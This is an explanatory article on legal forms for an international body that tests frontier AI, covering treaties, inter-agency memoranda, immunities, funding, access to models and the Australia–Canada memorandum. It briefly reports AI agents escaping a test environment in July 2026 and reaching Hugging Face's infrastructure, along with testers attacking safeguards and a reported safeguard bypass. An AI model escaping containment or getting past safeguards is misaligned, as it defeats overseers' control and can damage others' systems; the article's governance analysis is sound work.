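# Treaty or memorandum: the legal form of an international body that evaluates frontier AI

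## What a shared evaluation body is, and the legal instruments that can found one

A shared evaluation body is an institution that several governments run together to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) and to report what those systems can do and what risks they pose. For now, national offices called AI safety or AI security institutes do this work. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Several of these offices compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

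In the autumn of 2026, heads of government began to ask in public for a more permanent evaluation body, but left its legal basis open. They could found it through a treaty that parliaments ratify, memoranda between government agencies, a political charter, or a mixture of these. The choice affects how easily a member can leave, who can change the testing rules, and how soon the first test can take place.

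### What evaluating a frontier AI system involves

Outside testers depend on the access a developer gives them, because the developer owns the system and usually controls the computers it runs on. The most limited access is what any customer has, which is the ability to send prompts and read the answers. Testers learn more from a version without the usual refusals, because a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still contain a good deal of information about it. They learn still more if they can read the model's intermediate reasoning or inspect its internal activity.

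Then the testers look for dangerous abilities. They ask the model expert-level questions, have it spend hours trying to break into a simulated company network, or compare how novices do at a laboratory task with and without its help. The governments and companies that signed a declaration in Paris in November 2026 singled out cybersecurity, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control over AI systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). A reassuring result means little unless the testers tried hard, since a model with poor tools or too little time looks safer than it is. Testers also attack the safeguards, which are the refusals and monitoring meant to keep users from dangerous abilities, and record how much skill and time it takes to get past them.

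An evaluation ends in a report, often in two versions. The full findings go to the developer and a few officials, while the public gets a shorter version, because a detailed account of how a model helped plan an attack is itself dangerous.

Testing can also do damage. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists this with other incidents from the same months, all of which occurred in testing before the systems reached customers. A shared body would need well-isolated computers, and its members would have to agree on who pays for the damage if a system escapes.

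### Why governments might share the work

The British and American institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, asks why the assurance available to two countries should not be available to the other 191. The complaint is somewhat too broad, since anyone can read what the two institutes publish. But other governments have no say in which models and dangers the institutes examine, and they cannot see the confidential findings.

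Few of them could fill that gap alone. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in November that many countries lack the computing power and talent to develop AI, and that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams while low-income ones have six. Those teams deal with cyberattacks, so the figures are only a rough proxy for the ability to test AI. Members could also help by testing models in local languages, where an institute that tests only in English would miss problems. The UN's scientific panel on AI has stressed the value of such tests. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* reports that one of the panel's members, Vukosi Marivate, said models perform worse and may be less safe in many local languages, including African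 and Caribbean Creole languages.

Countries can also depend on another government's decisions about AI models. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a reported safeguard bypass. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it. A government that takes part in a shared body would at least have evaluators it had chosen involved in the evaluation.

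The case against sharing rests on secrecy and sovereignty. Each additional government that learns how a model can be misused could leak that knowledge. The US government also objects to the move toward international oversight altogether. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a milder line in November. She reportedly favoured closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways (Libnanews, 2026).

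### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at UN headquarters, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They also asked UN members to make use of the international arrangements that already exist and to consider founding a new institution. It would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and call governments together once AI systems passed certain levels of capability.

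The reported number of signatories rose after the launch. The launch list had leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, but none from the US, China, Britain or France. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the Commission a day later, and Gill reported 32 states and the Commission by late November. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and does not create an agency or set thresholds.

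The two sponsors of the appeal to keep AI under human control differ somewhat on what should follow. Stubb would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, inside the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN label. Støre looks to the G7 and G20, which he considers more focused. Both positions appear in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025.

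On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists the US, China, Google and Meta as absent and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks force.

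The Paris signatories went into more detail on evaluation, though, than the September ones. According to ABC Color, they undertook to build a common framework for assessing and managing risks, drawing on the Network's work, and to put non-sensitive results in standard formats into a public repository. This is part of a shared evaluation body's job, but nobody has yet been assigned to do it, and Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French communiqué.

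Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If governments wrote such a condition into national law, the Paris Call would gain considerable legal force, which it now lacks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also asked member states at the summit to start talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which would include independent evaluation of frontier models. Gill had said beforehand that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* also classes the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal,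 and adds that Guterres wants compatible national approaches rather than a single model for all.

In Brussels on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to take a common position and initiate an international agreement on AI safety. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories that develop advanced AI, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The UN General Assembly holds an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

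The Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek reprint of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, sees little hope that the US and China will now accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes a dedicated international standards body instead, modelled on those that govern global finance. But a treaty that limits how fast companies may build AI would require far more of the two powers than one that sets up a testing laboratory. A group of other states could set up a laboratory by treaty without them, though it would still need developers to grant it access.

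### The instruments

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules on treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as an international agreement between states, in writing and governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". It can consist of one document or several related ones. A *founding treaty* creates an organisation and serves as its charter.

States usually sign such a treaty and ratify it later. *Ratification* is a state's formal consent to a treaty it has signed, and in many countries the government may give it only after a parliamentary vote or review. *Entry into force* is the date from which the treaty binds the states that have ratified it, usually once a minimum number have done so. Under the Vienna Convention, states may instead agree to express their consent by signature alone or by an exchange of letters, so a treaty can bind them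 on the day their ministers sign.

An *inter-agency memorandum* is a written understanding between government agencies of different countries, such as two AI security institutes. The agencies usually state that it is not legally binding. A *political charter* founds a body and gives it organs and rules of procedure much like those in a treaty, but the governments or agencies that adopt it do not make it legally binding.

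A state that breaches a treaty violates international law and owes the other parties a remedy. Ignoring a political charter creates no such legal duty, though the other participants may expect an explanation. In practice the difference is smaller. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, so many treaty breaches never reach a judge. Governments also often keep non-binding promises for years because they want the cooperation to continue.

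An instrument's title is a poor guide to whether it is a treaty. The Charter of the United Nations is one, but the Charter of the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate, has an article disclaiming any legal rights or obligations. A "memorandum of understanding" may be either kind of instrument. The International Court of Justice held that one between Somalia and Kenya was a binding treaty, despite Somalia's objection.

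### How lawyers tell a binding text from a non-binding one

Lawyers begin with the words. Over decades, government legal advisers have built up two vocabularies, and a careful drafter does not mix them.

| Feature of the text | Suggests a treaty | Suggests a non-binding text |
|---|---|---|
| Main verbs | "shall", "agree", "undertake" | "will", "should", "intend" |
| Name for those taking part | "Parties" | "Participants" |
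| Start | "enters into force" | "takes effect" |
| Disputes | a court or arbitration | consultation only |
| Statement on status | obligations under international law | no legal rights or obligations |
| After signature | registration with the UN | no registration |

An instrument's legal status depends on whether the states intended to create legal obligations, not on any single row of the table. Judges infer that intention from the terms of the text and the circumstances in which the states drew it up. They give much less weight to what a minister later claims to have intended.

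Qatar v. Bahrain (1994) is the standard example. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of a meeting in Doha about a long-running dispute over islands and sea boundaries. Under the minutes, Saudi Arabia had until May 1991 to mediate, after which the dispute could go to the International Court of Justice. When Qatar went to the Court, Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister stated that he had never meant to commit his country to a binding agreement, and that under Bahrain's constitution he could not have done so on a question of territory. The Court held that the minutes were an international agreement because they listed commitments to which the governments had consented, and did not merely record a discussion. Having signed such a text, the minister could not later say that he had agreed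 only to a political understanding.

In Somalia v. Kenya (2017), the International Court of Justice held that a document titled "memorandum of understanding" was a valid treaty. Two ministers had signed it in April 2009, and in it each country agreed not to object when the other submitted its claim to the outer continental shelf to a UN commission. Somalia's parliament voted the memorandum down that August, but the Court held that it had been a treaty since the day of signature. Under one of its clauses, the memorandum entered into force upon signature, and Somalia's prime minister had authorized the signing minister in writing. The text did not require ratification, and Kenya had no reason to suspect that Somali law did. Kenya also argued that the memorandum obliged the two states to settle their sea boundary outside the Court, but the judges read the relevant paragraph more narrowly and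 let the case proceed.

Registration mattered in both disputes, but only as evidence. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN organ. In 1994 the Court said that registering an agreement late, or not at all, does not affect its validity. In 2017 it treated Kenya's registration of the memorandum, and Somalia's delay of almost five years before protesting, as evidence that the memorandum was a treaty. States can also rule out registration to show that they do not intend an agreement to be a treaty. The 35 states that adopted the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the political settlement on security in Europe, wrote into it that it was not eligible for registration.

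A signed document does not always bind a state, however. In 2012 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea examined "agreed minutes" that delegations from Bangladesh and Myanmar had signed in 1974, and found that they recorded only a conditional understanding reached during negotiations. Myanmar's delegation leader, a naval officer, had no authority to commit the state. The minutes in Bahrain's case were binding because their contents and signatories were different.

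Scholars disagree about how freely states can choose to keep a written commitment non-binding. Anthony Aust, a long-serving British Foreign Office lawyer, defended the use of memoranda as a deliberate choice that courts should respect. Jan Klabbers, in *The Concept of Treaty in International Law* (1996), doubted that states can make serious written commitments to each other and keep them outside the law. The disagreement matters most when a text does not specify whether it is binding. A drafter who wants a non-binding instrument can largely avoid the problem by including one sentence that says so, as long as the rest of the text and the governments' later conduct do not contradict it.

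The newest AI documents are easy to classify by these tests. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which followed a meeting on 12 November 2026, ministers "expressed their intention" to cooperate and "committed to explore collaboration" in "potential areas", including the testing of AI systems. It is hard to see how either government could breach a commitment to explore. Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, whereas a treaty in the sense of the Vienna Convention is an agreement between states. In the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company case, the International Court of Justice held in 1952 that an oil concession between Iran and a foreign company was a contract, not a treaty. A founding treaty could bind the governments that join it, but OpenAI or Anthropic would come under its rules through national law or contracts with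 the body.

### When agencies sign

An agreement between two agencies can be governed by international law, though an institute's director might not expect it. The Inter-American Juridical Committee, the legal advisory body of the Organization of American States, addressed such agreements in its 2020 guidelines on binding and non-binding agreements. It used the term "inter-institutional agreement" for a text concluded between ministries, agencies or regional authorities of different states. It found that such an agreement can be a treaty, a political commitment or a contract under national law, depending on its terms, the circumstances, the later practice and the governing law.

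A state agency's signature can create obligations under international law if the state has authorised the agency to conclude treaties. Countries differ on whether they ever give agencies that authority. So two institutes that write "shall" and "enters into force" into a memorandum about sharing test results may produce a treaty, or a text that only one side considers binding. The second outcome is arguably worse, because neither side learns of the disagreement until a dispute arises. Before signing, each institute should find out what its own law allows and ask what its counterpart's law allows.

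The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, added "non-legally binding international agreements" to its programme in 2023 and appointed the French jurist Mathias Forteau as special rapporteur. His first report, in 2024, dealt with the scope of the work. His second, in 2025, proposed draft conclusions and discussed how these agreements differ from treaties. Some governments and Commission members would prefer "instruments" in the topic's title, because "agreement" already suggests a legal bond. The Commission normally adopts a text twice, with a long interval for governments to comment, so a drafter at the end of 2026 should treat its output as useful material rather than settled rules. The final conclusions will offer guidance but will not bind states.

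### How long the body must last, and how often its rules must change

The choice between a binding and a non-binding text depends largely on how long the body must last. Developers will hesitate to hand an unreleased model to an office that may close after the next election, and experienced evaluators will hesitate to move abroad to work there. Members that want a laboratory still running in fifteen years therefore have reason to accept the slower start of a treaty, while a memorandum will probably do for a two-year trial of joint testing.

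The choice of instrument also depends on how often the rules must change. If members had agreed on testing rules in June 2026, they would have needed to revise them by August, after the escape from OpenAI's test environment showed that containment could fail. Agencies can amend a memorandum as soon as they agree on the new wording. A treaty amendment may need approval from every member's parliament, unless the treaty provides a quicker procedure.

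## Which of the body's tasks need binding law

A shared evaluation body could do part of its work without a binding agreement between its members. Other tasks need the law of one country, usually the one where the body has its offices, and a few need a treaty. Going through the tasks one at a time therefore makes it easier to choose a legal form.

### Hiring staff and signing contracts

A body can hire people, lease offices and rent computing power in its own name only if it has *legal personality*, the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An inter-agency memorandum does not create legal personality. Institutes that cooperate under a memorandum can have one institute employ the secretariat and sign contracts for all of them. This works for a handful of staff, but a large computing contract is riskier because the supplier can demand the whole sum from the institute that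 signed, even if the others have stopped paying their share.

A single state can give the body legal personality under its own law, and Swiss law makes this easy. An association becomes a legal person there once its written articles show that its members want it to exist as a corporate body. A foundation needs a formal deed, assets devoted to a purpose and an entry in the commercial register. The Financial Stability Board became a Swiss association in 2013, which let it sign contracts while keeping its non-binding charter. Members who want to steer the body will prefer an association because they can rewrite its articles, whereas a foundation's purpose is much harder to change.

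Britain uses an Order in Council, a decree that ministers draft and the monarch formally makes, to give an international organisation "the legal capacities of a body corporate". The *International Organisations Act 1968* permits such an order if the organisation's members include Britain and at least one other state. Both Houses of Parliament approved the draft of the *African Legal Support Facility (Legal Capacities) Order 2014* before the Queen made it that July.

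The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, now in the U.S. Code under *Privileges and Immunities of International Organizations* (2016), covers organisations in which the US takes part under a treaty or an Act of Congress, including an act that only funds US participation. The President must also name the organisation in an executive order. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which started as a Swiss foundation, obtained this status in 2006. The literature review *International AI Institutions* notes that US policy has drifted towards non-binding agreements, so a funding act may be more realistic than a treaty for an AI body. However, the President can revoke the status at any time and for any reason.

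An international body that is a separate legal person owes its own debts, and its members may not have to pay them. The International Tin Council, a treaty organisation in London, ran out of money in 1985 while propping up the price of tin. Its creditors sued the member governments, but the House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the members did not have to pay, because the Council was a separate legal person. A company selling computing to the evaluation body may, if it knows the case, want payment in advance or a government guarantee, whatever the body's legal form.

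### Standing towards other states

National law of this kind makes the body a legal person in one country's courts. To conclude a treaty with a state, or to hold one responsible for breaking its promises, the body also needs international legal personality. The basic text is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an advisory opinion that followed the murder of Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly had asked whether the UN itself could claim compensation from the government responsible.

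The UN Charter did not specify whether the organisation could bring claims itself, so the judges reasoned from the organisation's work. Its members had given it organs and tasks of its own, and had promised it "every assistance". It could not carry out those tasks if each claim required joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. The Court therefore concluded that the members must have given the UN the capacity to bring claims. All the judges agreed that it could claim for its own losses, and eleven of fifteen thought that it could also claim for the victim's.

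Under the opinion, a state has all the rights that international law recognises, whereas an organisation has only those that follow from its tasks, as stated or implied in its founding texts and shaped by later practice. A founding treaty should therefore say that the body tests models, holds confidential material and contracts with developers, rather than leave a court to infer these powers. The International Court of Justice also held that fifty states, "representing the vast majority" of the international community, could create a legal person that non-members had to recognise. Ten states could not rely on that passage, and a government outside the group might treat their laboratory as only a joint project.

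### Secret model information, lawsuits and searches

*Privileges and immunities* protect an international body, its files and its staff from national courts, searches and taxes. Their extent depends on the organisation's statutes, any protocol between its members and its headquarters agreement, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Immunity of International Organisations* (2026). A *headquarters agreement* is a treaty between the organisation and the state that hosts it. It typically settles when the police may enter the building, which taxes the body pays, how foreign staff get residence permits and how the two sides resolve disputes. Institutes working under a memorandum cannot conclude one, because their joint office would belong to an agency of the host state and a state cannot make a treaty with itself.

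The institutes can promise each other confidentiality, but each holds its copy of the findings under its own country's disclosure laws, and a judge in any of those countries may order the institute there to produce them. The confidentiality of shared findings therefore depends on the country whose laws protect them least.

Host-state law gives better protection. In the US, an organisation with the status described above has inviolable archives, and the authorities may not search its property "wherever located, and by whomsoever held", which seems to cover files on a rented server. Switzerland can protect even bodies without a founding treaty. Under the Swiss Confederation's *Host State Act* (2007), a "quasi-governmental" organisation may receive privileges if most of its members are states, public-law organisations or bodies with governmental functions, its structure resembles that of an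 intergovernmental organisation, and it operates in at least two countries. An association of national AI institutes could probably meet these conditions. The Swiss Confederation's *Host State Ordinance* (2007) lists inviolable archives and tax exemptions as possible privileges.

Britain is stricter, because the 1968 Act caps immunities at what an international agreement already in force requires it to grant. A memorandum that disclaims legal obligations requires none, so on the wording of the Act the government could give a body founded on one legal capacity but no immunity. To grant immunity, it would first have to conclude a binding agreement, either with another government or with the organisation itself. If Britain hosted an office of a body it had not joined, it could normally offer little beyond legal capacity and some tax relief.

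Host-state law protects the body's archive only within the host state, and the archive includes only the body's own files. In the Tin Council litigation, the House of Lords held that a document lost its protection once the Council had properly handed it to an outsider. Model weights that stay on the developer's computers would not be part of the archive. A founding treaty can extend protection beyond the host state by obliging every member to respect the archive and to punish officials who leak from it.

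Lawsuits are a realistic danger for a body whose reports can stop a company from launching a product. A memorandum leaves each agency with whatever immunity it already has as part of a state. US law protects the staff of a recognised organisation against suits over their official acts, and gives the organisation the same immunity as a foreign government. That immunity is narrower than it used to be. Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019) was a suit by Indian villagers over a coal plant that the World Bank's private-sector lender had financed. The US Supreme Court held that an organisation's immunity has the same exceptions as that of foreign governments today, including one for commercial activity. The Court called this a default rule, which an organisation's charter can replace with stronger protection. The founders therefore have a good reason to set the level of immunity in the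 treaty.

Immunity can prevent people with claims against an international body from suing it in national courts. In Waite and Kennedy v. Germany (1999), two men who had worked at the European Space Agency could not sue it in German courts, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted this largely because they had reasonable alternative ways to pursue their complaint. An evaluation body would need a staff tribunal for the same reason. It should also accept arbitration of outsiders' claims or carry insurance to cover them, since immunity would also stop a company from suing over damage an escaped model had done to its network.

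### Collecting contributions over many years

Agencies can record in a memorandum what they intend to pay, but most depend on annual budgets and cannot promise money that their parliament has not voted. A host state can commit its own funds. Governments can also give a foundation a large sum at the start, which then belongs to the foundation. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation, a British charity that raises money for vaccines, relies on legally binding, long-term pledges from governments. Long-term funding is therefore possible without a treaty if finance ministries sign contracts for it.

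A treaty can make contributions a condition of membership and provide that a member in arrears loses its vote. The UN Charter has such a rule, but members have not always enforced it. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the costs of two peacekeeping operations were UN expenses, which members must bear. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay, and the General Assembly avoided deciding whether the Soviet Union should lose its vote. Even with a treaty, the founders of an evaluation body would be wise to build a reserve that covers at least a year of expenses.

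### Obtaining models before release

A founding treaty helps least with access to models, because it reaches companies only through the laws of its members. Suppose ten states agree that developers must submit frontier models to the body thirty days before release. Each state then has to pass a law that requires this of developers under its jurisdiction and penalizes refusal. If one state fails to pass the law, the other nine have a claim against that state but not against the developer. Nuclear inspections work similarly. States accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and national law requires plant operators to let them in.

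The treaty can bind a developer only through the developer's home country, so if the US stays out, a developer in San Francisco owes the body nothing under it. The US government could also forbid the company to share a model with foreigners, and the 2026 interruption of British access to American models shows that foreign access does depend on its permission. California's Senate Bill 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and to report critical incidents, and none of these duties gives an outside tester access to a model.

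*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what countries without frontier developers have already put into law, which bears on whether they could act on their own. The sample includes the EU, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Brazil and Kenya, and excludes the US and China. Five researchers read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They coded each relevant provision under risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting, and also recorded where a completed search had found nothing. Of the 382 provisions they found, 22 percent were in binding law.

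Evaluation accounted for 136 provisions, of which six were binding. Only two of the six applied to the company that builds the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. (The abstract counts only the EU provision, so the Korean duty may be a borderline case.) Even the EU provision lets a developer do the testing itself. The two laws also define the most capable models differently. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ computing operations in training, while Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, with two further conditions. A treaty that relied on national definitions would cover different models in different member countries.

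The EU example qualifies the rule about the home country, because the AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. METR, an American evaluation non-profit, already has a contract to help the Office with methods for assessing loss of control. A shared body could seek a similar role. Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris Call would use the same leverage.

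A large market gives governments leverage over models that companies want to sell there. That leverage is weaker before release, when a developer can postpone its European launch, and it may not extend to a model that the company uses only in its own laboratory. Ten small countries would have even less leverage.

Most governments have to rely on voluntary access to models, as does Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no statutory mandate. Schwab and colleagues cite complaints from independent evaluators that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. A body with legal personality could improve on this by signing contracts with developers that specify how long before release it receives a model, which version it gets and with what tools. A contract binds the company directly, and developers might welcome one demanding test in place of ten. But they can still refuse to sign,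 or let the contract lapse after a bad report.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed building the system from the national level up. Governments would first regulate their own developers, and an international agency would then harmonise and monitor the national regimes. Countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. This sequence is right because national law has to impose the duty on developers. But one of the foundations Belfield listed in September 2024 was a US executive order, which President Trump revoked four months later.

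### Publishing unwelcome findings

Agencies can agree in a memorandum to publish on a fixed schedule, and members of the Network have published results of their joint testing exercises. But any minister can still tell their own agency to hold a report back. A Swiss association or foundation can publish without asking a government, but it risks a defamation suit in every country where people read the report.

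A treaty can give an international body's experts immunity from lawsuits over what they say. In 1995 Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges, commented in a magazine interview on litigation in Malaysia. Several companies sued him for defamation, and the Malaysian courts let the cases go ahead. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised that he was immune from legal action over the interview under a UN convention that Malaysia had joined. An evaluator employed by a Swiss association would have no such convention to invoke in their home country's courts.

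Staff also need protection from their own governments. In its 1949 opinion, the International Court of Justice reasoned that an agent who had to rely on his own state's protection might lose his independence. A treaty can forbid members to instruct the staff and can give the director a fixed term, but these protections do not always work. In 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, at the urging of the US. A tribunal for international staff ruled the dismissal unlawful a year later, but Bustani's successor was already in office. A founding treaty should therefore state the grounds on which members can remove the director and the majority they need to do so.

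### Findings that oblige someone to act

A finding obliges someone to act only if a law attaches a consequence to it. A treaty can do this for states, as the UN Charter does by obliging members to carry out Security Council decisions. Members of an evaluation body could likewise promise to suspend sales of any model that fails a test. Few governments would hand over that decision, and those that did would still need national laws to enforce it against companies. A simpler solution is for each country to write into its own law what happens when the body reports a serious danger, so that the body can remain purely advisory.

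The national institutes could not supply such consequences. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of their twenty jurisdictions. Only the European AI Office can act on its findings. The other ten, in Britain, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France, can only advise. An agency cannot pass on a power it does not have, so if these ten institutes pooled their work by memorandum, the joint body would have more staff but could still only advise. If the AI Office joined them, it would keep its powers over the EU market, but the joint body would not gain them.

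Other bodies in the same governments do have enforcement powers, however. Of the 144 public bodies in the mapping, 48 percent hold such powers, and most of the 144 are older institutions such as ministries and sectoral regulators. A country could, for instance, require its financial supervisor to respond when the shared body warns that a model makes bank fraud much easier. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps of this kind on their own, before any international agreement. This is convincing for a country's own market, but national action does not give anyone access to an unreleased model from a developer abroad.

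These figures should be treated with caution because the researchers coded what the texts provide for, and practice can be stricter. A Japanese expert, for example, told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers also excluded defence and national security rules, under which a government may have testing powers that it does not make public.

The table sets the tasks against the instruments.

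| Task | Inter-agency memorandum | Law of one host state | Founding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire staff, sign leases and computing contracts | One institute signs for all | Sufficient | Adds standing towards other states |
| Hold secret model information | Promises only; national disclosure laws still apply | Protects the body's files in that country; Britain first needs a binding agreement | Protects the files in every member state |
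| Resist lawsuits and searches | Only the immunity each agency already has | Protection in that country, which the US President can revoke | Protection in every member state, at the level the text sets |
| Collect contributions over many years | Pledges, usually year by year | Endowment or binding funding contracts | Compulsory contributions, with loss of vote for arrears |
| Obtain models before release | Voluntary access through each institute | Contracts with developers; compulsion if the host has developers or a large market | Members must legislate; no hold on developers whose home country stays out, except through members' markets |
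| Publish unwelcome findings | Each government can stop its own agency | Free to publish, but open to suits abroad | Immunity for staff and a protected director |
| Issue findings that oblige someone to act | Not possible | Consequences within that country's market | Members must act, through their own laws |

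## How to set up cooperation by inter-agency memorandum

Governments have so far arranged cooperation between their AI safety institutes through memoranda and joint statements. The most useful of these for a drafter is the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), because Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources put all fifteen clauses online.

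### The Australia–Canada memorandum, clause by clause

The Australian and Canadian industry ministries signed the memorandum, although it mainly covers cooperation between the two countries' institutes. Officials signed it rather than ministers: a deputy secretary for Australia, and a director-general for Canada on behalf of the head of its institute. Signing at ministry level suited Australia, which was still setting up its institute in late May, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). It also means that neither country needs a new memorandum if it renames its institute or merges it with another office.

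Under clause 1 the ministries only "seek to provide a framework for technical cooperation". Clause 2 lists what the cooperation "may include": exchanging information on risks and evaluation methods, coordinating work on standards, studying AI-generated content such as deepfakes, researching testing tools and safeguards, and exchanging staff. The ministries have not promised to do any of this, and they can add other areas by mutual consent.

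Clause 3 comes closest to a commitment. Each ministry names its responsible officials within 30 days, and together they write a workplan within 180 days. If the memorandum took effect around 5 March, when Australia published it, the workplan was due at the start of September. The workplan could schedule joint tests or only two workshops. Drafters who want joint tests should therefore name the first one in the memorandum.

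Clause 4 leaves intellectual property to separate contracts. Institutes that build test questions together would want to agree on those contracts early, because otherwise they will not know who may reuse the questions or show them to a developer.

Clause 5 lets the ministries exchange information but does not authorise them to share anything classified. This is a serious limit for evaluators, because a government would classify a detailed finding that a model can help someone design a pathogen, and the ministries would have to send it through some other channel.

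Clause 6 makes most other material confidential by default, though the protection is weak. Each country's disclosure laws take precedence, and a ministry that intends to pass something on "will seek to provide reasonable notice". The clause exempts information that the recipient already had, found in public sources, received from someone else or worked out independently, as well as anything the supplier has agreed in writing to release. It does not specify whether confidentiality continues after the memorandum ends, so a drafter should add a sentence on this. Clause 7 excludes personal information from the exchange unless the ministries make further arrangements.

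Under clause 8, each ministry coordinates with the other "as appropriate" before releasing general information about the joint work. The clause does not give either side a veto or oblige anyone to publish test results. Clause 9 makes all the activities subject to each country's own laws and policies.

Clause 10, on funding, is the strictest of the fifteen. Under it, each ministry pays its own costs, neither funds the other, and neither should expect the other to spend more because of the memorandum. A joint secretariat or a shared computing budget would therefore need a separate agreement.

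Under clauses 11 and 12, the ministries settle disputes by consultation, never before a court or a third party, and the memorandum "does not create any legally binding rights or obligations". Under clauses 13 to 15, it took effect on the date of the last signature and has no end date. The ministries can amend it at any time by written consent, and either can leave with six months' written notice. Because the text is not binding, a ministry that stopped cooperating immediately would break its commitment but not international law. The notice period still helps both institutes judge how far ahead they can reasonably plan.

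### The other bilateral memoranda

Britain and the US had signed a memorandum two years earlier. According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes intended to "perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This is more specific than anything in the Australia–Canada text, and easy to carry out, because testing a public model does not require special access from its developer. In November 2024 the institutes went further and published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had given them access to before release.

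The British and American institutes also agreed to share information in line with national laws "and contracts". The Australia–Canada clauses on information mention laws and policies but not contracts. A drafter should include contracts, because an institute usually receives an unreleased model under an agreement with the developer, which may limit with whom the institute can share information.

Three more arrangements followed in 2026. In May, Australia and Britain agreed to share expertise, do joint research and support the Network. In July, the Canadian and Korean institutes signed a memorandum in their own names, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). A ministry had signed for Canada in its arrangement with Australia four months earlier, so a country can evidently have either a ministry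 or its institute sign. The announcement describes the exchange of information in almost the same words as the Australia–Canada text, which suggests that Canada works from a template.

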